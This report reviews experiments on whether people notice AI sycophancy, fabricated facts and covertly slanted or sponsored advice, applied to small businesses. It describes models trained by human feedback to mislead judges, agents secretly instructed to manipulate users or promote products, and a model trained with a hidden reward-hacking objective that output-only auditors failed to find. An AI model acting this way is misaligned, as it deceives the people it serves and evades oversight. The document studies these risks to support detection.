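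Parikh points out that if developers trained their models on questions like the "right?" ones, a fixed test of such questions would wrongly suggest that the problem had been solved. The study measures how far models shift towards the user's view but not how much harm this does, and some agreement, such as approving of someone's choice of cat name, is harmless. Anthropic's figures for personal guidance and Jiang and colleagues' reversal tests are better guides to more consequential agreement.

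Personalisation makes models somewhat more likely to agree when they shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, reports that giving 14 models a profile of the user directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This may matter for a small firm whose assistant remembers the owner's opinions and past plans.

### Why satisfaction ratings are a poor alarm

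Satisfaction ratings do not reliably warn of sycophancy. They rose with sycophancy in the Science experiments and stayed level among the students in Bo and colleagues' study. If staff at the furniture shop give their assistant five stars, it could be because the advice is good or because the assistant agrees with them. Collecting more ratings does not remove this ambiguity, which also affects providers with millions of ratings, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update of 2025.

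People do not always reward flattery, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also examined three large collections of human choices between AI answers. The more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the agreement was often warranted. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, people in one collection favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, but in another they slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Ratings therefore encourage flattery only weakly and inconsistently, so they are also an unreliable way to detect it.

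Ratings might reveal gushing praise, since people trust it less. But a provider that relied on them could remove the compliments and leave the undue agreement, which would then be harder to notice.

Users can judge an assistant better by its results than by how satisfied they feel. The students in Bo and colleagues' study rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, but correctly thought that their programs had improved more with the less sycophantic one. They could see the program's score on the screen. A café owner who changes the menu on an assistant's advice can check the takings a few weeks later, but has no such quick check on a plan for a second branch.

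### From paid participants to a working firm

None of these experiments took place in a firm, where flattery could be easier or harder to notice. The participants spent minutes with a chatbot, while an owner may use one for months. Longer use gives people more chances to catch an assistant contradicting itself, and some Reddit users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) concluded that they could no longer trust ChatGPT's evaluations. But long use could also make constant agreement seem normal, and no experiment here followed people for long enough to find out.

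Bo and colleagues' participants were students aged 20 to 23. An experienced shopkeeper knows far more about selling sofas than those students knew about machine learning, and should be better at noticing when an AI agrees with a mistake about sofas. But the students may be a fair comparison when the same shopkeeper asks about tax, employment law or a lease.

The participants also had no money of their own at stake. An owner with money at stake has a stronger reason to check, but also a stronger wish to hear that the plan is good. The closest evidence is the live chat in the Science paper, where people discussed real conflicts of their own. Sycophancy still affected them, though less than it affected people who were imagining a dispute.

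Finally, the participants worked alone. People in a firm can often ask a colleague, and this may be the most useful difference for the firm. Readers in Rehani and colleagues' studies easily recognised sycophancy in other people's conversations once they had specific questions to answer. The furniture shop's owner could show the bookkeeper the whole conversation about the second branch and ask whether the assistant had disagreed with anything. The bookkeeper would not need to know anything about AI, but would need to feel free to tell the owner that the plan was bad. A sole trader would have to ask someone outside the business.

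## Experiments on catching fabricated facts and sources

A false fact should be easier to catch than flattery, because a reader can check it. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in AI answers and counting how many of them people find. Their results give some idea of the real recognition rate, which the furniture shop example assumed to be 30%.

### Shoppers, doctors and teachers

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 lay people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or arranging a group dinner. Each person read three answers of about 200 words, with the task's requirements displayed alongside. Two of the answers broke a requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. Spotting these errors required no outside knowledge. Participants named the error in 38% of the faulty answers and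 raised false alarms on only about 1% of all answers. When the assistant had first asked two questions about the person's preferences, participants named the error in 30% of the faulty answers, though that difference could be due to chance. In this group, people caught 23% of errors on topics the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% of errors on other topics.

The researchers later explained each error and asked whether people had noticed it. Participants said they had noticed 45% of the errors and suspected something in another 23%, although hindsight may have inflated both numbers. When they had only suspected something, they still accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time. So some errors went unreported even though participants had doubts.

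The assistant described its sources accurately, so these errors were not fabrications. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues also tried factual errors, which contradicted a source that the reader could open. Six people found the broken requirement and one found the factual error. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main study because so few people found them, though with such a small sample the true detection rate could be as high as about 24%.

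Doctors did better on medical cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

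If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the doctors with faulty advice got about 62% of the three with planted errors right, or 54% using the trial's adjusted difference. This is only a rough measure of how often they recognised the errors, because some may never have looked at the advice. The doctors with error-free advice got 9.5% of cases wrong, so they rejected a sound recommendation in at most roughly that share of cases.

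*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers believed a colleague had suggested the mark, and others believed an AI had. When the suggestion was too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one if the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague and 1.6 if it supposedly came from an AI, compared with 3 points if they had left it unchanged. When the suggestion was too high, the supposed source made no significant difference. Every suggestion was wrong, so the experiment could not show how often teachers would reject a correct one.

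Teachers therefore give marks closer to a suggested mark whoever it comes from, and the AI label increased this effect by 22% for harsh marks, after statistical adjustment.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used errors that had arisen naturally. The researchers, then mostly at Google DeepMind, asked 475 online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and the workers could use the web for research. Individual judgements were right 75% of the time. That figure includes accurate sentences correctly judged as accurate, so the share of errors caught could be higher or lower. The workers also knew that their whole job was to find errors, which is rarely true of someone drafting an email to a supplier.

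### Why fluent errors pass

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested it on 1,372 people using puzzles whose obvious answer tends to be wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, compared with people who had no chatbot, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, people accepted the faulty answers 73% of the time and overruled them 20% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica report, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*.

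Accepting the chatbot's answer can be reasonable. Based on the figures from the first experiment, access to the chatbot improves accuracy on average as long as it is right more than three times in eight, and real assistants usually do far better than that. A café owner who accepts every answer may be using limited time well, but will never report a fault.

Readers also judge reliability by an answer's wording, which is a poor guide. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, and called the difference the calibration gap. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The model's internal confidence also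 separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's confidence did (the discrimination gap), so the wording left out some of the available information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review, cites studies in which users took fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of those said they recognised them by their poor content. People who rely on that cue will miss a well-written fabrication.

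AI advice can also make people less likely to recognise that they don't know something. Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because AI models usually get these wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that AI gets wrong. The rise in confidence is more worrying for a small firm, since someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it.

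Looking things up also takes effort. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, which is more than anyone running a shop can check. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake or when the AI had a good record. One had checked the AI's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In medical research, users defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

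### Training on human approval

The way developers train models may make errors harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that would get high ratings. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge whether answers from models before and after this training were correct. The share of wrong judgements rose from 43% to 59% on a question-answering task and from 31% to 46% on a programming task. The training had made the answers more convincing but not more correct. Models trained towards correctness misled people far less often, so the problem was rewarding approval as a stand-in for correctness.

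Human judges look slightly better in later experiments. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who discussed a question with a model were no more accurate than the model alone, but its wrong guesses swayed them less than its correct ones. Some who resisted a wrong guess had questioned the model in different ways until it contradicted itself. Jain and colleagues found that people were most useful where the study's AI fact-checker was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the majority verdict of several people was right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI.

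### Do better models leave harder errors?

Published fabrication rates tend to describe older models than those in current use. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers to questions about a set of documents. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, but only 2 of 15 answers from Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages explicitly, contained hallucinations. In an audit of health answers described by AIhub (2026), researchers asked chatbots for lists of ten scientific references and got no fully accurate list in 25 attempts. These rates, and the 4.8% that OpenAI gave for GPT-5, are too old or too specialised to apply to the models of late 2026.

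Yazan and colleagues wanted to build a test from questions that two search-equipped models had both answered badly, but found that current models could answer most of them, a sign of progress. They wrote five of their six questions themselves, looking for topics on which sources conflict or are only partly right.

Errors are harder to catch when a web search may turn up support for them. In one experiment, 199 people used a chatbot that was wrong half the time and could check its answers however they liked. Those who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages were not more accurate. However, the test put web search at some disadvantage, because the researchers had chosen the wrong answers from common misleading search results.

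Better models also make fewer errors, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when these are rare, as in the visual searches described earlier. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Detection also declines the longer someone keeps watch, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes in its summary of this research.

Two-thirds of the answers in Zheng and colleagues' study were faulty, and the affected doctors received faulty advice in half of their cases. If rare faults are harder to spot in text, as they are in images, staff at a firm where only 1% of outputs are faulty should recognise a smaller share of them than the participants in these experiments did.

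But a lower recognition rate does not cancel out the benefit of a better model. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and staff catch 40% of them, so 12 get through. If a better model makes 10 errors in the same number of outputs and staff catch only 30%, 7 get through. The firm is better off, although it now notices 3 errors instead of 8 and has fewer to report. The gain can disappear if the firm uses the better model much more. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a review agency whose error rate halves while AI triples the number of applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by half. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate, but a sole trader has no employer to provide that pay.

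### Knowing the trade and knowing the technology

Experience in a trade helps people resist wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

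| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were hardly more accurate than the others when the advice was correct, but more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones when it was wrong. They still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

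The evidence that technical knowledge helps is weaker. Among the Greek teachers, those who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred most to harsh AI marks. In Bo and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy, familiarity with machine learning did not predict who noticed it. Even a reporter who covers AI lost their job this year for publishing quotes that an AI had made up, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). But Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI and chatbot terms were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. A café owner could acquire that kind of familiarity without training in machine learning.

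Bookkeepers often seem able to catch AI's bookkeeping errors without knowing how models work. Dext, which sells accounting software, surveyed 500 UK accountants and bookkeepers. Half of the firms had seen clients lose money by relying on tax or financial advice from chatbots, according to Accountancy Age's *AI 'slop' in the books* (2026). The errors they reported most often were misinterpreted business expenses (46%) and incorrect VAT claims or charges (41%), according to City AM's *Businesses are suffering financial losses from faulty AI advice*. Dext has an interest in these results, and accountants can't report the errors they missed. Still, they recognised mistakes that their clients had acted on.

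Bookkeepers may need a different kind of check, though. The accountancy magazine AB Magazine argues that traditional reviews miss invented figures because they are designed to catch human mistakes, such as slips in calculation. According to the magazine, an analytical review, which checks whether a figure is plausible given everything else, would have exposed a US$200bn error in material published by EY, one of the largest accountancy firms.

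The furniture shop owner's trade knowledge does not help them check the assistant's explanation of VAT, though they may feel as able to judge it as an answer about furniture.

### Warnings, training and links

Warnings help people notice that an AI makes errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, about 200 people classified samples with the help of a biased AI. Afterwards, 93% of those who received a warning said they had detected errors, compared with 82% of the others. This is much easier than catching a particular error, because participants only had to notice one mistake in the whole session. Those who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to rate the AI as more helpful, which is another reason to distrust satisfaction ratings.

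It is less clear whether training works. The Pakistani trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it shows only that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune. Practice may do more. The unassisted accuracy of Jain and colleagues' pool of workers rose from 75% to 83% as they gained experience of fact-checking. Most staff in a small firm will never get that much practice, or learn afterwards which of their judgements were right. When Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them how they had done on each puzzle, performance improved, but faulty AI answers still reduced accuracy. Megalokonomou, who co-wrote the teacher study, told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing training for teachers on that basis.

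Telling users how confident an AI is has had mixed results. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers judged its accuracy better and both gaps narrowed. Jain and colleagues showed workers an AI fact-checker's verdict with a confidence score, and when the verdict was wrong, these workers did significantly worse than unassisted ones. Rewording explanations also requires access to the model's internal confidence, which a firm renting a chatbot is unlikely to have.

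Links to sources only help people who open them. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study opened at least one source for 46% of answers, or 37% if the assistant had asked questions first. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. Unopened links may even do harm if they reassure the reader.

Showing people the evidence itself worked better. When Jain and colleagues gave workers search results and quoted passages without any AI verdict, the workers' accuracy on the hardest sentences rose from 69% to 73%. Accuracy improved on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not measurably fall where it was wrong. The benefit disappeared once the workers had more practice, and by then seeing the AI's full reasoning with its verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. Asking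 an assistant to quote the sentence it relies on is easy for inexperienced staff to try, as long as someone confirms that the quote exists.

### One AI checking another

Some UK business leaders already use one AI to check another's facts, according to a survey by the research company GWI, reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). Woollacott calls this an accident waiting to happen. In the same survey, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading, but this figure doesn't show whether cross-checking made such decisions more or less common.

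There is a good case for using a second model if accuracy is the only concern. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right on 88% of sentences, compared with 75% for individual people. The best result, 91%, came from using the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise taking a majority vote among people who could see its evidence. Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but this was a correlation, and those people may have been more careful anyway.

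Current models find many errors without help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because different systems missed different errors. In all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repaired 82% of deliberately corrupted answers on its own, and 91% when it also had a user's comment about the problem.

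Subtler errors are harder for automatic checkers too. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a detector for hallucinations in financial text. It caught 99% of overt errors but missed 47% of errors in the size of a figure and 46% of implicit claims. It also wrongly flagged 12% of sound outputs when looking for implicit claims. Human annotators often disagreed about implicit claims, so some of the detector's apparent mistakes are debatable. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a checker that flagged everything would score 100 out of 100 on that test.

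People can also defer to the second AI, as Jain and colleagues found when they showed people verdicts with reasoning. MIT News describes a four-week study in which 67 people judged whether news items were fake. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their performance without it had declined. Jain and colleagues' workers, by contrast, improved, and many of them had practised without seeing an AI's verdict.

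A small firm could avoid much of this by using the second model to choose what to read and leaving the judgement to a person. Suppose the furniture shop's owner runs all 400 weekly conversations through a checker that catches 71% of faults, like Litvak's best system, and wrongly flags 12% of sound conversations, like the financial detector. These rates come from quite different tasks, so this is only an illustration. The checker would flag about three of the four faulty conversations and 48 sound ones. If the owner spent an hour each week reading 20 of the flagged conversations, about one would contain a real fault, compared with one every five weeks from reading at random. The owner would have to give the checker the shop's actual returns policy, because otherwise it could not detect that the 60-day rule was invented.

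## Experiments on noticing manipulation and slanted advice

A checker can catch an invented returns policy by comparing it with the shop's real one. No document allows the same check when a sales tool pushes one washing machine a little too hard, because everything the tool says about the machine may be true. Experiments on manipulative output usually measure how much an AI changed people's choices, and some also record how many people suspected the AI of trying to influence them.

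### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying far more than the person needed. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. One agent tried to help. Another had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third was also given a set of psychological tactics for doing so.

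People switched to a harmful purchase in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the helpful agent, 28% and 36%. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful choice in about 42% of cases with the manipulative agents and 13% with the helpful one.

The researchers did not ask whether the agent had an ulterior motive, but some participants raised it in their feedback. Among those making purchasing decisions, 13% did so after talking to the plain manipulative agent and 29% after talking to the one with tactics, while nobody did so after talking to the helpful agent. Each group had only about 39 people, so the difference between the two manipulative agents could be due to chance. If it is real, the tactics made the agent easier to notice without making it more effective. Both figures are minimums because participants may have had doubts they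 didn't write down. Most participants still described the manipulative agents as helpful.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test on its Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). In the financial part, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either chatted with a model that was covertly arguing for one fund or read cards that favoured one. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 35% switched after reading the cards, 65% after chatting with a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, and 62% after chatting with a model that had the same covert goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. The model had less of an advantage over the cards when the choice was between health supplements. The cards changed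 46% of preferences, the manipulative model 55%, and the model instructed not to deceive 41%.

Participants also rated whether the chatbot had been "balanced and objective". The chatbot in the financial part argued one side throughout, yet its average rating was about 3.5 out of 5. In the health part the average was about 2.6, and participants also found the chatbot repetitive. People may well notice one-sided advice when it is given clumsily.

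Watching for obvious pressure may not help much. In conversations about public policy, an automatic judge found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30% of replies from the model instructed to use them and 9% of replies from the other model. The two models changed people's minds about equally often. Conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change minds, although this is only a correlation. On a small set of difficult examples, experts and lay people agreed no better than chance about which replies were manipulative, so a shop owner who reports a manipulative reply may struggle to convince whoever reads the report.

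### Advertising inside the answer

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a situation close to that of the electrical retailer's sales tool. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbots ran on five leading models of early 2026. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

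Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
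| Chatbot instructed to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22% of people using the openly persuasive chatbot and 15% of those using the covert one reported any bias. People who noticed the openly persuasive chatbot's bias usually named the right books, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious.

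The chatbots rarely made things up. They wrote more about the sponsored books and described the others flatly or with caveats. Those caveats and flat descriptions predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book did. A customer who checks every claim about the recommended book would probably find nothing wrong, because much of the persuasion is in what the chatbot writes about the alternatives.

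The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score. Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but that drop could be due to chance. The experiment could also have missed a real reduction of up to about 12 percentage points. Warnings about sycophancy had a similarly weak effect.

The books were cheap, and the researchers had asked participants not to look them up elsewhere, whereas a café owner choosing an oven would probably compare prices and read reviews. The sponsored books were also reasonable matches for what people had asked for, so participants lost little by choosing one. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points.

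An earlier experiment suggests that people can see an advertisement without recognising it as one. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot that, for some of them, included product promotions in its answers. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% noticed no advertising. Participants generally noticed the products but did not necessarily think of them as ads. They also rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads.

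### Recognising manipulation, and whom people blame

People do much better when someone asks them to look for manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed eleven pairs of chatbot answers to 34 people aged 18 to 29. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, but one contained a manipulative pattern and the other did not. For each pair, the interviewer asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive.

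The paper reports that participants recognised 83% of the patterns, but it also gives an average of about 7.5 out of 11, or 68%. Unrequested product recommendations were among the easiest to recognise. Of the 34 participants, 31 spotted them, but only 17 spotted excessive flattery. People who missed a pattern often mistook it for ordinary politeness or looked only at whether the chatbot answered the question. Participants' self-rated knowledge of AI had no clear connection with how many patterns they recognised.

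In Shi and colleagues' study, 91% of people recognised product promotion, compared with only 22% in the e-book study. Shi and colleagues' participants could compare the answer with a neutral one, and an interviewer asked them about manipulation. The product links were also out of place, because the user had asked what colour of light helps with sleep. The e-book readers had asked for a recommendation, so getting one did not look suspicious. An assistant that a firm uses to choose suppliers is more like the e-book chatbot.

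Even when participants recognised the pattern, they still preferred the manipulative answer in 18% of cases. Some enjoyed the flattery or found the behaviour convenient. But only one of the 31 people who recognised the product promotion preferred it, so staff who spot hidden advertising will probably object.

It is less obvious whom they would complain to. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 blamed the model and 2 blamed the user. When it made up references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. Others thought the responsibility was shared or did not know whom to blame. People who think models just behave like this have less reason to report a problem than those who blame the company, who at least have somewhere to send a complaint.

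In a small firm, slanted advice has several possible causes. If a furniture shop's chatbot promotes a particular brand of sofa, the cause could be the model's provider, the software company that rents out the chatbot, or an instruction the shop wrote and forgot about.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

An assistant can also influence people while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. It changed the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

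*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people, using biased suggestions for completing their sentences. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing in schools, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's views again moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of the suggestions' influence.

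These writers could reject any suggestion, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain why that did not protect them. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A café owner might agree with every sentence in a draft reply to a bad review and never consider the apology the assistant left out.

People may be less likely to notice a slant they share. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with a system that suggested mostly positive or mostly negative phrases. Writers who disagreed with the suggestions noticed the bias, but those who agreed did not realise the system was biased until the researchers told them. One thought the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad. If this applies to firms, an owner who already likes a supplier will be less likely to notice that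 the assistant favours it.

Pointing out a distortion may not make people reject it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote about political opinions with and without AI. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated and more competent when they used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them. A small firm might likewise knowingly accept an AI's distorted version of an email if it sounds more professional.

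### Biased shortlists

Small employers are unlikely to have a personnel department to question an AI's choice of job applicants. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well ordinary people question such choices. They gave 528 Americans the CVs of five applicants and four minutes to choose three to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

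Participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the simulated AI recommended only white or only non-white applicants for well-paid jobs, about 90% of shortlists had a majority from the recommended group, whichever group it favoured. Participants also closely followed subtler bias, favouring white applicants for well-paid jobs 75% of the time when the AI did so 74% of the time.

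The closest measure of suspicion was a question about the quality of the recommendations. In some conditions, people who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them, so doubting the tool did not reliably protect applicants. Neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI's use in hiring helped predict who would follow the biased recommendations.

Some participants took a test of their own unconscious racial associations before choosing, similar to an exercise employers use in bias training. The test appeared to increase selection of applicants who did not fit the job's racial stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the benefit is uncertain.

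Participants had little chance to spot a pattern, because each saw only three sets of AI recommendations. Even the most extreme bias can look like chance in a single shortlist, because a fair tool that picked two of the four qualified applicants at random would pick both white applicants one time in six. A shop that hires twice a year would need several years to see enough shortlists to become suspicious.

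### One supplier, 60% of the time

Milder slants take much longer to detect. Suppose the café owner asks an assistant each week which of two equally good coffee suppliers to order from. A fair assistant would recommend each of them 50% of the time, but this one recommends Supplier A 60% of the time.

Any single recommendation of Supplier A is defensible and is very weak evidence of a slant. A slanted assistant recommends Supplier A 60% of the time and a fair one 50%, so the slanted assistant is only 1.2 times as likely to make that recommendation. If the owner initially saw a 10% chance of this slant, one such recommendation should raise that to about 12%.

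After 20 weeks, the owner would expect to see Supplier A recommended about 12 times. But a fair assistant would recommend it at least that often in a quarter of 20-week periods. The owner would need about 194 recommendations, or nearly four years of weekly orders, to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the assistant recommended Supplier A 90% of the time, about a dozen recommendations would be enough.

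This is why manipulative output is harder than the other kinds to detect from one conversation. A single conversation can contain all the evidence of an invented policy or undue agreement, but with the wholesalers, the fault is in the proportion, which no individual answer shows. The recognition rate for a single output in the earlier sampling formula is therefore close to zero. Reading more outputs one at a time hardly helps, so the owner has to count them.

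The owner also has to know what a fair split would be. Wholesalers differ in price and reliability, so a 60% share for Supplier A may be right if it is slightly better. The owner has to know what to count as well, because someone who checks 20 suppliers for favouritism, with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, should expect about one to look favoured by chance.

The owner can test for favouritism without having to decide what a fair answer would be. They can paste in two similar quotes and ask which is better, then swap the suppliers' names and ask again in a new conversation. Only the names change, so a fair assistant should not favour either name overall. Confirming a weak preference would still take a couple of hundred questions, but the owner could ask them over a few days instead of waiting four years.

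Pooling recommendations from many firms would reveal the slant even faster. If 1,000 cafés used the same assistant, one week's recommendations would be more than enough. But the company able to see all of them may be the one that sold the promotion. Providers have good reason to look for invented refund policies in their data, but much less reason to look for a bias that earns them money.

### What expert auditors needed

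Trained people can also struggle when they see only a model's outputs. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a blind auditing exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. Someone who saw only one of these recipes would be unlikely to suspect a hidden objective.

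Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, using methods such as searching the training data and examining the concepts active inside the model. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

A small firm is unlikely to discover an unknown objective by chatting with its assistant, because it has the same limited access as the team that failed, less time, and no training. That one failure does not prove that the task is impossible from outputs alone, since a different team might have succeeded.

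A small firm's task can be much narrower than that of the auditors, who had to work out what to look for. A café owner who suspects that the assistant favours Supplier A can test this by swapping the suppliers' names and counting how often it recommends each, without access to the model's internals. Finding out why the assistant favours Supplier A would still take someone with the access that the three successful teams had.

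## What deploying organisations check in practice

A café owner can test an AI assistant for favouritism, but someone has to think of doing it. Most evidence on whether firms check their AI systems at all comes from what the firms themselves report.

### Most firms report some checking

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT), has the most detailed British figures. Between February and May 2025, interviewers for DSIT telephoned the person responsible for technology at 3,500 businesses. They asked the 700 firms that used AI how much human input or checking its outputs received, and 67% reported a significant amount, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. Firms with 5 to 9 employees and large firms were equally likely to report at least some (87%), while mid-sized firms were less likely to (77%).

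This is weak evidence that small firms check about as much as large ones, because the question combined input with checking. A manager who writes careful instructions and then uses whatever comes back could truthfully report significant input. The answers also don't show what share of outputs people read, or what they compare those outputs with. If staff at the furniture shop carefully read two-thirds of what their assistant writes, and recognise 30% of the faults they read, they will catch only 20% of all faults.

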